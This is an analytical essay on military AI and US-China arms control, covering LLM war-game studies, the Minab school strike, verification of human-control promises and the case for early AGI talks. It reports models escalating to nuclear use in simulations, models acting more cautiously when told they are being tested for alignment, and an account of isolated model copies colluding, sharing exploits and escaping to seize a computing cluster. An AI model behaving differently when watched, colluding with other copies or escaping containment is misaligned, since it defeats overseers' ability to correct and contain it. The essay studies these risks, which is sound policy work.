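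The researchers told some teams that the weapon was very accurate and others that it wasn't, and also varied how well trained its crew was. Neither measurably changed what the experts recommended. This is somewhat worrying, since one hopes people would set stricter rules for a less accurate weapon. After the misfire, the experts' choices did depend on whether China seemed to want to escalate or to keep things as they were.

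Lamparth and colleagues then had three language models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, simulate the same teams. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the humans did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon do the targeting. The models were poor at imitating disagreement. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

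In other simulations, the models act as the leaders. In the best-known early example, Rivera and colleagues (2024) put five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in charge of invented countries. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that all five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally took violent or nuclear action, although peaceful actions were more common. A 2025 study with 12 newer models found much the same. Companies have since replaced nearly all of these models, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

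*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used more recent models and a much more detailed game. Payne, of King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. In each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

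The table shows how often each model reached a given level. Each model played 14 times, counting both sides of its game against itself.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time when there was no deadline and every time when there was one. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so he can't attribute the whole change to the deadline.

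The other concerns accidents. Payne's program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one, and only the side that had the accident knew about it. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars happened this way. It had chosen a "final nuclear warning" in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, and an accident turned each choice into all-out war. A malfunction could do the same to a leader who has already escalated that far.

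Across all the games, the models also never chose any of the eight options that involved making a concession.

A newer and larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), had less alarming results. It collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to many variations of 151 short scenarios written by experts. In the escalation scenarios, each model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. The models recommended threatening to use them 8% to 22% of the time, depending on the model.

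I suspect much of the gap between the two studies' results comes from their design. Payne's models played against an opponent for many turns and could lose, while the models in the benchmark answered only one question. The studies also tested partly different models.

Jensen and colleagues also found that the models' answers were unstable. They asked every question five times, and in the escalation scenarios a model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the questions. On 24%, it recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something non-nuclear in others. A staff officer who asked such a model for advice only once wouldn't know whether it would give the same answer again.

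### What a simulated crisis can't show

The results also depend on things that shouldn't matter. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they were to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 20.7. When he added the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values", it fell to 7.3, and all 20 models became less willing. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. If one sentence or a change of language changes the results this much, a laboratory score is a poor guide to what the same model would do in a military headquarters, with different instructions and documents.

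A more basic problem with games in which a model plays the president is that no government says it wants a model in that role. Besides the United States and China, five other nuclear-armed states have promised in some form to keep people in control of nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. In practice, a model is more likely to summarise reports or draft options for staff. Other officers will then read its work, lawyers may object to it, and the commander may ignore it or call someone who knows more. Perry World House similarly argues that the military effects of AI depend more on organisations than on what any single model can do.

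A more useful experiment would have experienced officers work with a model and compare their decisions with those of officers who had none. Lamparth and colleagues tested both people and models, but the people and the models played separately. The cadets received advice from what they thought was an AI, but only about the shape of an aeroplane. Jensen and colleagues say researchers still need to study how people and models interact.

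### AI in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and American forces used the Maven Smart System from the start. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the system helped them identify the most important targets and choose weapons. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). The first day's figure averages one target every 86 seconds, although many people were working in parallel.

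On that first day, two American missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. This is the best-documented targeting error of the war, but accounts differ on how much AI contributed to it.

The original mistake was in a database, where the Defense Intelligence Agency still listed the school building as a military target because it had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, according to Just Security. Satellite images show that the school was separated from the base some time between 2013 and 2016 and had its own fence and playgrounds. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who blamed human error and old information.

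Later reports didn't contradict this, but they made the software's role look larger. In July The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relayed a CNN story about alerts in the Pentagon's targeting platform that prompted users to recheck old intelligence. CNN's sources said that officials had bypassed the alerts for "expediency". In September Bloomberg reported on an unreleased Pentagon review. According to the summary in Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), the investigators blamed flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI.

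I think the mistake began with people, not an algorithm. They had wrongly recorded the school as a barracks years earlier, and a fast process with too few people checking passed the error on. This resembles the story of the officer who accepts a wrong recommendation, except that here the recommendation was wrong because of its input. The software also seems to have produced a correct warning that might have prevented the mistake, but the people involved ignored it.

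US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, has responded by tightening its procedures and using AI more widely to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). These AI checks might work. The Decoder describes a proposal to compare target lists automatically with public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person, which could well have flagged the school at Minab.

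There is less evidence that AI has made targeting safer overall. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) studied the American military's early experiments with Maven in Somalia and found no sign that Maven reduced civilian harm. Harm rose after the military introduced the system, but this alone doesn't show that Maven caused the increase.

Minab shows that AI-assisted targeting can contribute to terrible mistakes, but not that AI starts wars, because this war had already begun that morning on the president's order. The war does suggest another route, which the four pathways leave out. If AI makes leaders expect a quick win, they may be more willing to start or expand a war. This can happen even when the software works as intended, and former officials told O'Connor that the systems had mostly worked that way. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that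 leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Nine months later Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers. Feldstein's view is one expert's interpretation, though, and American leaders have expected quick victories before without AI.

### China's forces, and incidents with the United States

We know much less about China. Qi writes that both countries have already integrated AI widely into their weapons, support platforms and other systems, and that Xi has repeatedly called for faster "intelligentization" of the armed forces. But Qi doesn't name any Chinese system or describe one in use. China hasn't fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, so there is no Chinese equivalent of the record from Iran. Outsiders can't say how often a Chinese officer overrules the software, or what the software does when its radio link fails.

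Nobody has publicly traced any incident between American and Chinese forces to AI, though people fear that AI could cause a crisis between the two powers through cyber defence, a false warning or a drone. People caused the Hainan collision and seized the underwater drone, and I know of no later encounter that either government has blamed on AI. The errors on record come from American wars and military operations in the Middle East.

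American and Chinese ships and aircraft meet often and have so far avoided war, which is somewhat reassuring. But the two militaries have used advanced AI for only a few years, and never in a serious crisis with each other. Outsiders would also find it hard to tell when an AI had made a wrong recommendation. If a Chinese captain turned towards an American ship because of an AI classification error, the Americans would see only an aggressive captain, and his navy would have little reason to correct them. Sun thinks the probability of an AI-powered crisis can't be calculated yet, because there isn't enough data on how military AI fails in real use.

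## The military measures on offer and whether they could be checked

In September 2026, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, Brookings published *Advancing human control of military AI*, two papers by an American and a Chinese expert that propose ways to keep people in charge of military AI. The experts, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang, an associate professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, had both taken part in the Track 2 dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua.

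According to AsiaOne, Sisson wants only humans to be allowed to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command and control or its strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would bar AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He also wants protection for energy, finance and healthcare, a shared definition of "meaningful human control", and a military hotline for AI incidents. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

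These measures are mostly promises about who makes a decision, and none would take a weapon out of service. Such promises are harder to check than limits on weapons, because a rival can see a missile much more easily than it can see who decided to fire it.

### A person decides on nuclear use

Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, so the remaining work is to formalize that promise and specify what it requires. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* recommends that the major nuclear powers make a formal commitment, ideally a binding one.

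MacCarthy and Schonander's account of Lima suggests that the promise would change almost nothing about the leader's own decision. Christopher Ford, a former US arms control official, calls the promise "low-hanging fruit" in New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that authoritarian leaders are even less inclined than elected ones to delegate the decision. Chinese military writers have also warned against automation. One of them, writing in the Chinese military's newspaper, cited the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 as a reason not to automate nuclear retaliation, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Experts indicate evolving safeguards for early warning counterstrike posture*.

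The promise would do more if it also covered the steps before the decision. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decision to use nuclear weapons. A warning officer who reports that missiles are on their way is informing that decision, so under the Pentagon's promise software could not send the report by itself. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, points out that the Trump administration did not publish a review in 2025, which leaves the Pentagon's promise in some doubt. But nobody has explicitly revoked it, and the general then commanding US nuclear forces repeated it to the Senate in March 2025.

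A person in the loop also needs a real chance to disagree with the AI. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* says that, at a minimum, leaders must know when an assessment comes from AI, be able to challenge its assumptions and confidence level, and have the authority and time to disregard it. An armed force could make most of this routine by marking every AI judgement on the briefing screen, keeping the original sensor data within reach, and rehearsing alerts with the software switched off. But procedures cannot lengthen a missile's flight time, which limits how long leaders have to decide.

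Saalman, who works with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), searched official documents, technical journals and the press for signs of AI around both countries' nuclear forces. A US Air Force centre lists possible uses of AI in the equipment that carries nuclear orders, including the president's conference calls. She also found signs that AI helps maintain the B-52 bomber and plan its missions, but no explicit mention of AI in the Trident or Minuteman missiles.

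In China, a state missile company began working in 2015 on deep learning to recognise targets and combine data from several radars. Researchers at an air force academy have reportedly used AI to predict the course of hypersonic missiles. Either technique could affect what China's leaders hear in the first minutes of an alert.

Saalman's evidence is weaker for some weapons than for others. In her summary she lists precision guidance in China's DF-26 missile among the AI functions she surveyed, but in the body she writes only that AI "would" improve the missile's ability to hit moving ships. Her evidence better supports her more general conclusion that outsiders can't tell at which stages China's promise of human control applies, because China publishes much less about its nuclear command than the United States does.

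Neither country would have a regular way to find out if the other let software take over more of the warning work, though it might learn of it from a contract notice, a leak or a spy. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), warns that even a government that kept the promise could be misled by its software. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, cites a CNN report of false AI intelligence about a Chinese ship during the war with Iran.

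Some officials would prefer a simpler rule to a list of conditions. Robin Geiss, head of the UN's disarmament research institute, told the South China Morning Post that countries broadly agree that nuclear command should remain strictly outside the reach of AI. But US commanders have already said they will use AI to speed up human decisions in nuclear command, so the United States could not sign such a rule in good faith without changing its plans.

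### No autonomous attack on nuclear command

Experts have proposed at least three versions of this measure. Jiang would ban AI from attacking nuclear command systems autonomously, and Sisson would require a person to start any such attack. Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under Biden, goes further in his reply to Sisson, published alongside Xiao's. He suggests both governments promise not to use AI at all to interfere with each other's nuclear command.

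Suppose an American general orders an AI tool to disable the ground station for China's missile-warning satellites. That would break Kahl's pledge, but not Sisson's or Jiang's, because a person gave the order. Kahl's version therefore protects more, since Chinese officers would lose their warning data whether or not a person gave the order. But the general could still order the same attack with software that didn't use AI. To rule that out, the two governments would have to ban all interference with nuclear command, and their armed forces may want to keep that option for a war.

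To carry out any of the three, programmers would have to make cyber tools stop, or refer the decision to a person, whenever a target might belong to nuclear command. The tools would need to recognise such targets, but neither government is likely to give the other a list of its nuclear networks, since an enemy could use it to choose what to hit. Some links also carry both nuclear and conventional traffic, as Sun noted, and their owners may prefer not to disclose that.

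In the invented Taiwan crisis, the American software had no information that the foreign server it disabled also served a satellite ground station, so a ban on attacking nuclear command wouldn't have stopped it. A broader rule requiring a person to approve every action outside one's own networks would have given someone a chance to ask what else the server did.

That was also the only hostile act in the scenario that software carried out alone. People took or approved the other main steps, so promises to require human authorisation would not have changed them.

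A country that lost part of its nuclear command would probably notice quickly, and its engineers might trace the attack to a government. They would find it much harder to learn whether anyone had ordered it. Sisson warns that an autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control. A government that had attacked on purpose would have a strong reason to blame one of these, and the victim would have no sure way to tell whether the explanation was true.

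### Human authorisation of cyberattacks, and protection for infrastructure

Sisson's rule for strategically important infrastructure depends on what counts as initiating an attack. An officer might approve an operation against a power grid on Monday and leave an AI agent to choose the substations over the next three weeks. She would have initiated the attack even though the agent decided which towns lost power. A tighter rule would require a named officer to approve each target and each damaging step. The governments would also have to decide which attacks count as major. They could set a threshold based on effects such as deaths or hours without electricity, although an attacker learns the full effects only afterwards.

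*Tipping the Scales* (2025), a CNAS report, warns that future AI systems could carry out whole cyberattacks at machine speed, which would make it harder for people to de-escalate. That speed is a good reason to require an officer's approval, but it is also why armed forces might resist the rule. A ten-minute wait for approval would make little difference to an attack on infrastructure, since attackers often spend months inside a power company's network before they can do serious damage. The delay would matter more to defenders, who may have only seconds to stop an intruder.

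If a country broke a rule that a human must approve every cyberattack, outsiders would find it almost impossible to tell. Investigators can study the malicious code, the timing and the servers, but an attack that an officer approved can leave the same traces as one that an AI launched by itself. The attacker could keep a record of the approval, but would probably be reluctant to show it to the victim.

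Jiang's proposed protection for infrastructure would be easier to monitor if the governments promised not to attack certain services at all. Hospital staff know within minutes when their computers fail. Investigators would still have to work out who was responsible, but not whether a person or a program chose the target. Brookings listed hospitals, dams, water treatment plants and electrical grids as possible subjects for the official talks in 2024, because both countries are vulnerable to attacks on them.

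The two countries have already made a promise of this kind. In 2015, UN experts from 20 governments, including the United States and China, agreed that states should not intentionally damage other countries' critical infrastructure through unlawful cyber operations. In February 2024, US agencies said that Chinese state hackers had broken into American energy, transport and water networks to be able to disrupt those services in a crisis. China denies this, and in 2025 it accused the US National Security Agency of breaking into China's national time service.

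An intruder who waits inside a network hasn't damaged anything yet, so the 2015 wording doesn't clearly apply. A new promise could ban the intrusion itself, but spies use the same kind of access to collect information, and neither government is likely to give up spying. The promise would also be hard to keep in a war, when a power station might supply both a city and a naval base. A promise not to attack hospitals is probably the best place to start, since the laws of war already protect them and attacking them brings little military gain.

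### One drone, two meanings of human control

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, broadly defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator". The directive doesn't ban such weapons, but some need approval from senior officials before development and again before use, and all must let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

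The Pentagon chose the word "judgment" deliberately. Saalman explains that US officials speak of human control for nuclear weapons but only of human judgment for conventional ones. Michael Horowitz, who helped draft the directive while at the Pentagon, says the phrase "human in the loop" wrongly suggests that someone supervises a weapon all the way to impact. In 2023 a State Department advisory board urged the government to resist the phrase "human control" for the same reason. The distinction between the two standards is harder to apply when one bomber or missile can carry either kind of warhead.

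China's definition is much narrower. In a paper for UN talks in 2018, it listed five features of a lethal autonomous weapon:

- It is lethal.
- It works without human intervention throughout its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills regardless of the situation or target.
- It learns by itself and can exceed what people expect of it.

China later used the same features to describe the "unacceptable" autonomous weapons it would prohibit, and said other kinds needed only measures to reduce their risks. If a weapon must have all five features to be banned, the ban would cover almost nothing an army would want to buy, because commanders have little use for a weapon that attacks indiscriminately and can't be stopped.

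China's statements about human control are broader, but they do not specify which weapons they cover. In 2021 it told the UN that "relevant weapon systems" must be under human control and that people must be able to suspend them at any time. Saalman notes that China returned to the phrase "relevant weapon systems" in its November 2025 arms control white paper, a year after Xi spoke specifically about nuclear weapons in Lima. A defence ministry spokesman used the phrase again in March, according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026).

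The difference matters for a drone such as the Israeli Harpy, which China bought in the 1990s. It circles over an area, listens for radar signals and dives into their source. In a hypothetical crisis, the US and Chinese navies each send a newer version with a radio link to patrol a patch of sea for four hours. Both countries have promised to keep their weapons under "meaningful human control". Jamming then cuts both links.

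When jamming cuts the link to a drone that hunts radars, the American commander lets it continue. He chose the area, the time limit and the type of target, and his government considers that enough human judgement. The Chinese commander's decision depends on whether the drone is a "relevant" weapon. If it is, people must be able to suspend it at any time, so it should fly home when it loses the link. If it isn't, because it attacks only radars and he could have recalled it before the jamming, he can let it continue too. Either government could say that it had kept its promise, and the crew of a radar ship could not tell which rule the drone was following.

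Jiang's shared definition is meant to solve this problem. To be useful, it would have to cover particular kinds of weapon and specify what the operator sees, how long he has to decide, whether he can stop an attack, and what the weapon does when it loses contact. Sun adds that a government should be able to show that its control is real, because many operators today give only formal approval.

Officials are unlikely to agree on all this soon. Even the Track 2 experts settled on separate American and Chinese lists of terms, as Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* explains. In *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, Jiang himself calls for more research on what meaningful human control looks like in practice. Neither government has explained how the Shenzhen understanding will work, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Trump and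 Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

### Why software inside a weapon is hard to inspect

Inspectors under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty could count missiles and watch crews destroy them. But a drone that needs human permission to fire can look exactly like one that doesn't, because the difference may be a single software setting. Kahl says that AI tools with military uses, such as hacking software, may sit on both civilian and military networks, and that an observer can rarely tell which military drones or satellites use AI.

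Suppose China let American inspectors examine one drone. They would first have to make sure that they had the software the drone uses in service, not a version prepared for their visit. They could probably follow the ordinary code, including a rule that the drone must wait for an order. But the part that recognises targets would be a neural network, made up of millions of numbers set during training. Reading those numbers wouldn't tell them whether the drone might mistake a fishing boat in fog for a warship. They would have to test it on many images, and it could still fail on one they hadn't tried.

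After inspectors left, a technician could install different software on a drone in minutes. Inspectors can partly guard against this with a digital fingerprint, a short code that is calculated from the software and changes if anyone alters it. If the fingerprint is the same at the next visit, the drone has the same software as before. But the drone may have run other software between visits, and its fingerprint can't show what software is on the thousand drones in another hangar.

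China would also have a good reason to keep the inspectors out. With a copy of the recognition software, American engineers could look for paint patterns that made a destroyer look like a ferry. Kahl warns that the openness needed to check an agreement could expose weaknesses and help spies. The legal scholar Ashley Deeks calls the combination of government secrecy and opaque AI a "double black box", and DiNapoli (2026) draws on her work in *The End of the Loop* to argue for meaningful human control at the Pentagon. Deeks is concerned with a country's oversight of its own armed forces, and a foreign inspector has even less access than a member of Congress.

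Governments could still check a few things. Kahl suggests that they exchange their principles for testing military AI and documents describing their test procedures, but not the code. After an accident, they could show each other the system's records, though each would choose which ones to show. Hardware is easier to examine than software. If a weapon can't fire until an operator closes a physical switch, an inspector can confirm this by tracing the wiring. But such a switch suits a crewed missile launcher much better than a drone 300 kilometres from its operator.

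### Is the most secret subject a poor place to start?

These difficulties support an objection to the whole military agenda. Armed forces guard their targeting software and nuclear command more closely than almost anything else, so diplomats who begin with military AI are starting with the subject they can learn least about. AI companies keep secrets too, but they publish some of their safety tests, and training a frontier model takes large data centres. Talks on military AI might produce promises that nobody can check and leave the governments feeling safer than they are.

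The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no system of inspections, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

Supporters of the military agenda can reply that a promise may change how armed forces behave even if no other country can check it. A government that intends to keep its promise has to turn it into orders. Engineers write those orders into the requirements for new systems, and instructors teach them. No foreign government inspects compliance with Directive 3000.09, but an American team still has to convince senior officials before it can build certain autonomous weapons. An officer who has practised getting a second person's approval for years will probably seek it in a crisis, and if her superior tells her to skip it, she can cite a written rule.

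Two older promises give some idea of when this works. In 1991 George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev each announced that his country would withdraw large numbers of short-range nuclear weapons. Both countries withdrew thousands of weapons without a treaty or inspections, although the United States later accused Russia of not fully keeping its promise. In 1998 Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin agreed that the United States and China would not aim their strategic nuclear missiles at each other. Neither country could check where the other's missiles were aimed, and crews could restore the old targets quickly, so the agreement was a friendly gesture with little military effect.

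The 1991 promises worked largely because both leaders wanted to get rid of the weapons anyway. Some of the AI measures might work for the same reason. No government wants its own software to start a nuclear war, so each side benefits from keeping people in charge of nuclear decisions and of attacks on nuclear command, even if the other cheats. But under a limit on autonomous drones at the front, the side that waits for a person's approval may lose the battle to one that doesn't. R Street's worry about promises that hurt whoever honours them is most convincing for this measure.

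It is harder to know whether a Chinese promise would reach the officers who run the systems. The United States has published its directive on autonomous weapons, but China has no known public equivalent. Both governments could publish the orders that carry out a new promise without revealing any code. This wouldn't prove that anyone obeyed the orders, but each side would know what the other had told its officers to do.

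## The case for discussing AGI and loss of control early

The case for early talks about AGI is mostly about timing. Governments can learn from military mistakes and crises. A navy that fires on the wrong ship can change its rules afterwards, and Washington and Moscow set up a hotline within a year of the Cuban missile crisis. Advocates of early talks doubt that anyone would get a similar chance after losing control of a superintelligence. They also expect an agreement to take years, and they think neither government will want one once it believes it is about to win the race to AGI.

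### A mistake that nobody could correct

The starkest version of the argument comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for about two decades. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, its researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty to postpone superintelligence. They think humanity would probably survive AI's other large dangers, including new biological weapons and wars that AI helps to cause, but might never regain control from a superintelligence that took it.

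Scher and colleagues doubt that companies could prevent this with today's methods. Engineers don't write a model's goals line by line. As with a drone's targeting software, nobody can read the trained model to find out how it would behave in an unfamiliar situation.

A runaway agent on a company's servers would be much harder to stop if it were superintelligent. If it had learned in training that interruptions lower its score, it might escape before anyone thought of switching it off. If it were also better than the engineers at hacking and persuading people, they might not get another chance to stop it.

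Nobody knows how likely a catastrophic loss of control is. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. These are opinions about something that has never happened, so there is no record of past forecasts to check them against. But the case for early talks doesn't depend on the risk being as high as 10%. The MIRI team points out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

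Losing control of a superintelligence and fighting a nuclear war that began with a false alarm would both be irreversible, so irreversibility distinguishes the two agendas less than some supporters suggest. But governments have had eighty years to build hotlines, treaties and habits of caution around nuclear weapons, and they have almost nothing similar for superintelligence.

Critics call such scenarios speculative. In July 2026, the newsletter *Faster, Please!* made this objection to *AI 2040*, a scenario from the nonprofit research group AI Futures Project in which the United States and China delay superintelligence by a decade. The newsletter argued that one plainly absurd premise is reason enough to dismiss the whole scenario. That is a fair test for a prediction, but the AI Futures Project offers its scenario as a recommendation. Diplomats can also prepare for a danger without accepting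 any particular account of how it will unfold.

They have at least one real case to study. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, describes how the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face escaped. Several copies that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate and exchanged hundreds of thousands of messages. They shared flaws they had found in the software around them, used these to escape, took over an OpenAI computing cluster and then broke into several organisations. Anthropic and the British government's AI Security Institute have since reported similar but less serious incidents.

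Engineers contained the escape, as a sceptic can point out, but the people most worried about superintelligence fear a system too capable for engineers to contain.

### What three years of delay could cost

Some invented numbers make the timing argument easier to judge. Suppose that each year, if nobody has yet built an AI capable of permanently escaping human control, there is a 10% chance that someone will. Suppose also that the United States and China need four years to get from serious talks to a working agreement.

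If the chance of getting through each year safely is 90%, the chance of getting through four years is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. An agreement that takes four years to complete therefore has about a 34% chance of coming too late if the governments start work on it today. If they spend three years on military AI first, they finish after seven years, and the chance rises to about 52%. In general, if the yearly risk is p and the agreement takes effect after n years, the chance that it comes too late is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

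The table shows how the result changes with the yearly chance. The last column comes from the unrounded figures.

| Yearly chance of the danger | Too late if talks start now | Too late if they start in three years | Added by waiting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 4% | 7% | 3 points |
| 5% | 19% | 30% | 12 points |
| 10% | 34% | 52% | 18 points |
| 20% | 59% | 79% | 20 points |
| 30% | 76% | 92% | 16 points |
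| 50% | 94% | 99% | 5 points |

Delaying talks most reduces the chance of an agreement in time if the yearly chance of the danger arriving is about 17%. For someone who puts the yearly chance at 1%, the reduction is only three percentage points, and they may reasonably think that the risk of an accidental war deserves the time. Someone who puts it at 50% should expect an agreement that takes four years to negotiate to come too late whenever the talks begin, and should want something much quicker than a treaty, such as an emergency line or a promise that companies can carry out in weeks. The argument for starting a long negotiation now is therefore strongest for people who think the danger is neither remote nor imminent.

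The last column also overstates what early talks would achieve, because talks can fail. If the talks had a one in five chance of producing a working agreement, the 18 points in the main example would shrink to fewer than four.

Two of the assumptions could easily be wrong. First, the yearly chance may not stay the same. If it is 5% in the first year and rises by five points each year, the probability of being too late is 42% if talks start now and 80% if they start in three years. Second, the time needed to negotiate may change, since governments can move faster when they are frightened. If the yearly chance stayed constant but waiting three years cut the negotiation from four years to two, the probability of being too late would be 41%, only a little worse than starting now.

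Scher and colleagues at MIRI expect waiting to make the negotiation harder, because companies will have spread more AI chips around the world and governments that have grasped the value of superintelligence may have built secret facilities. The team also wants limits in place before anyone trains a dangerous model, because afterwards inspectors would have to control every computer that could run it.

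Some arms control talks have been slow and others fast. The United States and the Soviet Union began formal negotiations on intermediate-range missiles in 1981 and signed the treaty in 1987, after a Soviet walkout that lasted more than a year. The United States and Russia negotiated New START in about a year, from 2009 to 2010, but their officials had decades of experience with inspections. American and Chinese officials have no such experience with AI, so four years for AI talks isn't obviously too pessimistic.

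The calculation also assumes that officials must finish one subject before they start the other. If they can prepare an AGI agreement while they discuss drones, most of the harm from delay disappears. IFP proposes something close to this, with the two governments using their AI dialogue to draft guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities and to discuss how they could check compliance with an agreement if they ever needed one. If three years of such preparation cut the later negotiation to one year, the governments would finish as early as if they had started full negotiations today.

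### How fast AI is improving

Choosing a row of the table depends partly on how fast AI is improving. In November 2026 METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, published an outside study of one leading laboratory, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small team spent 11 weeks on the study. The team reviewed internal test results for released and unreleased models, figures on computing power and staff, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

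METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task has an answer that someone can check, such as fixing a program so that it passes its tests. The estimate is less informative about work that is harder to score, such as deciding whether the program is worth writing. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance with the research. If the whole industry kept up this doubled pace, AI would progress as much during a four-year negotiation as it would have in eight years at the earlier pace.

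The estimate is uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't follow the whole argument. IFP adds that Epoch AI, which runs its own tests, had seen no recent speed-up in AI generally as of August. Better measurements may not settle this soon. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR study of public models, found that the abilities most useful for AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

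Forecasters disagree about what the speed-up means. If AI helps researchers build better AI, which then helps them even more, progress could keep accelerating. This is called recursive self-improvement, and it might lead to a sudden jump in AI capabilities, called an intelligence explosion. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the simplest extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, though she calls this extrapolation "naive". Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

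Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is more cautious about an intelligence explosion. Better models do more research work, which speeds up research and yields better models, but the process could slow down at any of these stages. For example, researchers need scarce chips to test their ideas, so a million AI assistants might have to wait for the same computers. Davidson thinks METR's findings indicate that full automation of AI research is clearly closer, but he considers an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable".

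The forecasts have also moved a lot within a year. In January 2026 the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* quoted Malcolm Murray, an AI risk expert, as saying that many people had pushed their dates back because AI was good at some tasks and poor at others. By November the AI Futures Project (2026) had published an update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". Diplomatic plans built around a single date will probably have to change before the next summit. These swings are a reason to distrust confident claims that AGI is decades away or that it will arrive next year.

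Horowitz and Kahn's point about slow adoption applies less to AI laboratories than to armies or hospitals, because a laboratory can use a new model in its own research as soon as it works. The wider economy might take twenty years to reorganise around AI while a few companies automate most of their research in two.

### Bargaining before one side expects to win

Imagine that in 2029 an American company has an AI that does the work of its whole research staff, and officials in Washington expect superintelligence within six months. Chinese companies are a year behind. The United States would have little reason to accept a limit, because it would be giving up what looks like a decisive advantage. China would badly want a limit but might have little to offer in return.

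The two governments are closer to equal today. IFP puts the American lead in AI models at about eight months and calls it fragile, since a rival could steal the best model. Neither government knows whether such a lead will matter, so both might accept a limit as insurance before they know which of them will need it.

The weak point in this argument is that the American government already behaves as if it were winning. Two weeks before the Washington summit, Bessent ruled out a pause, saying "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause". According to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), his remark leaves open whether he would change his mind if China agreed to slow down. American officials can only find out what China would accept by asking, which is a modest but good argument for putting the question on the agenda.

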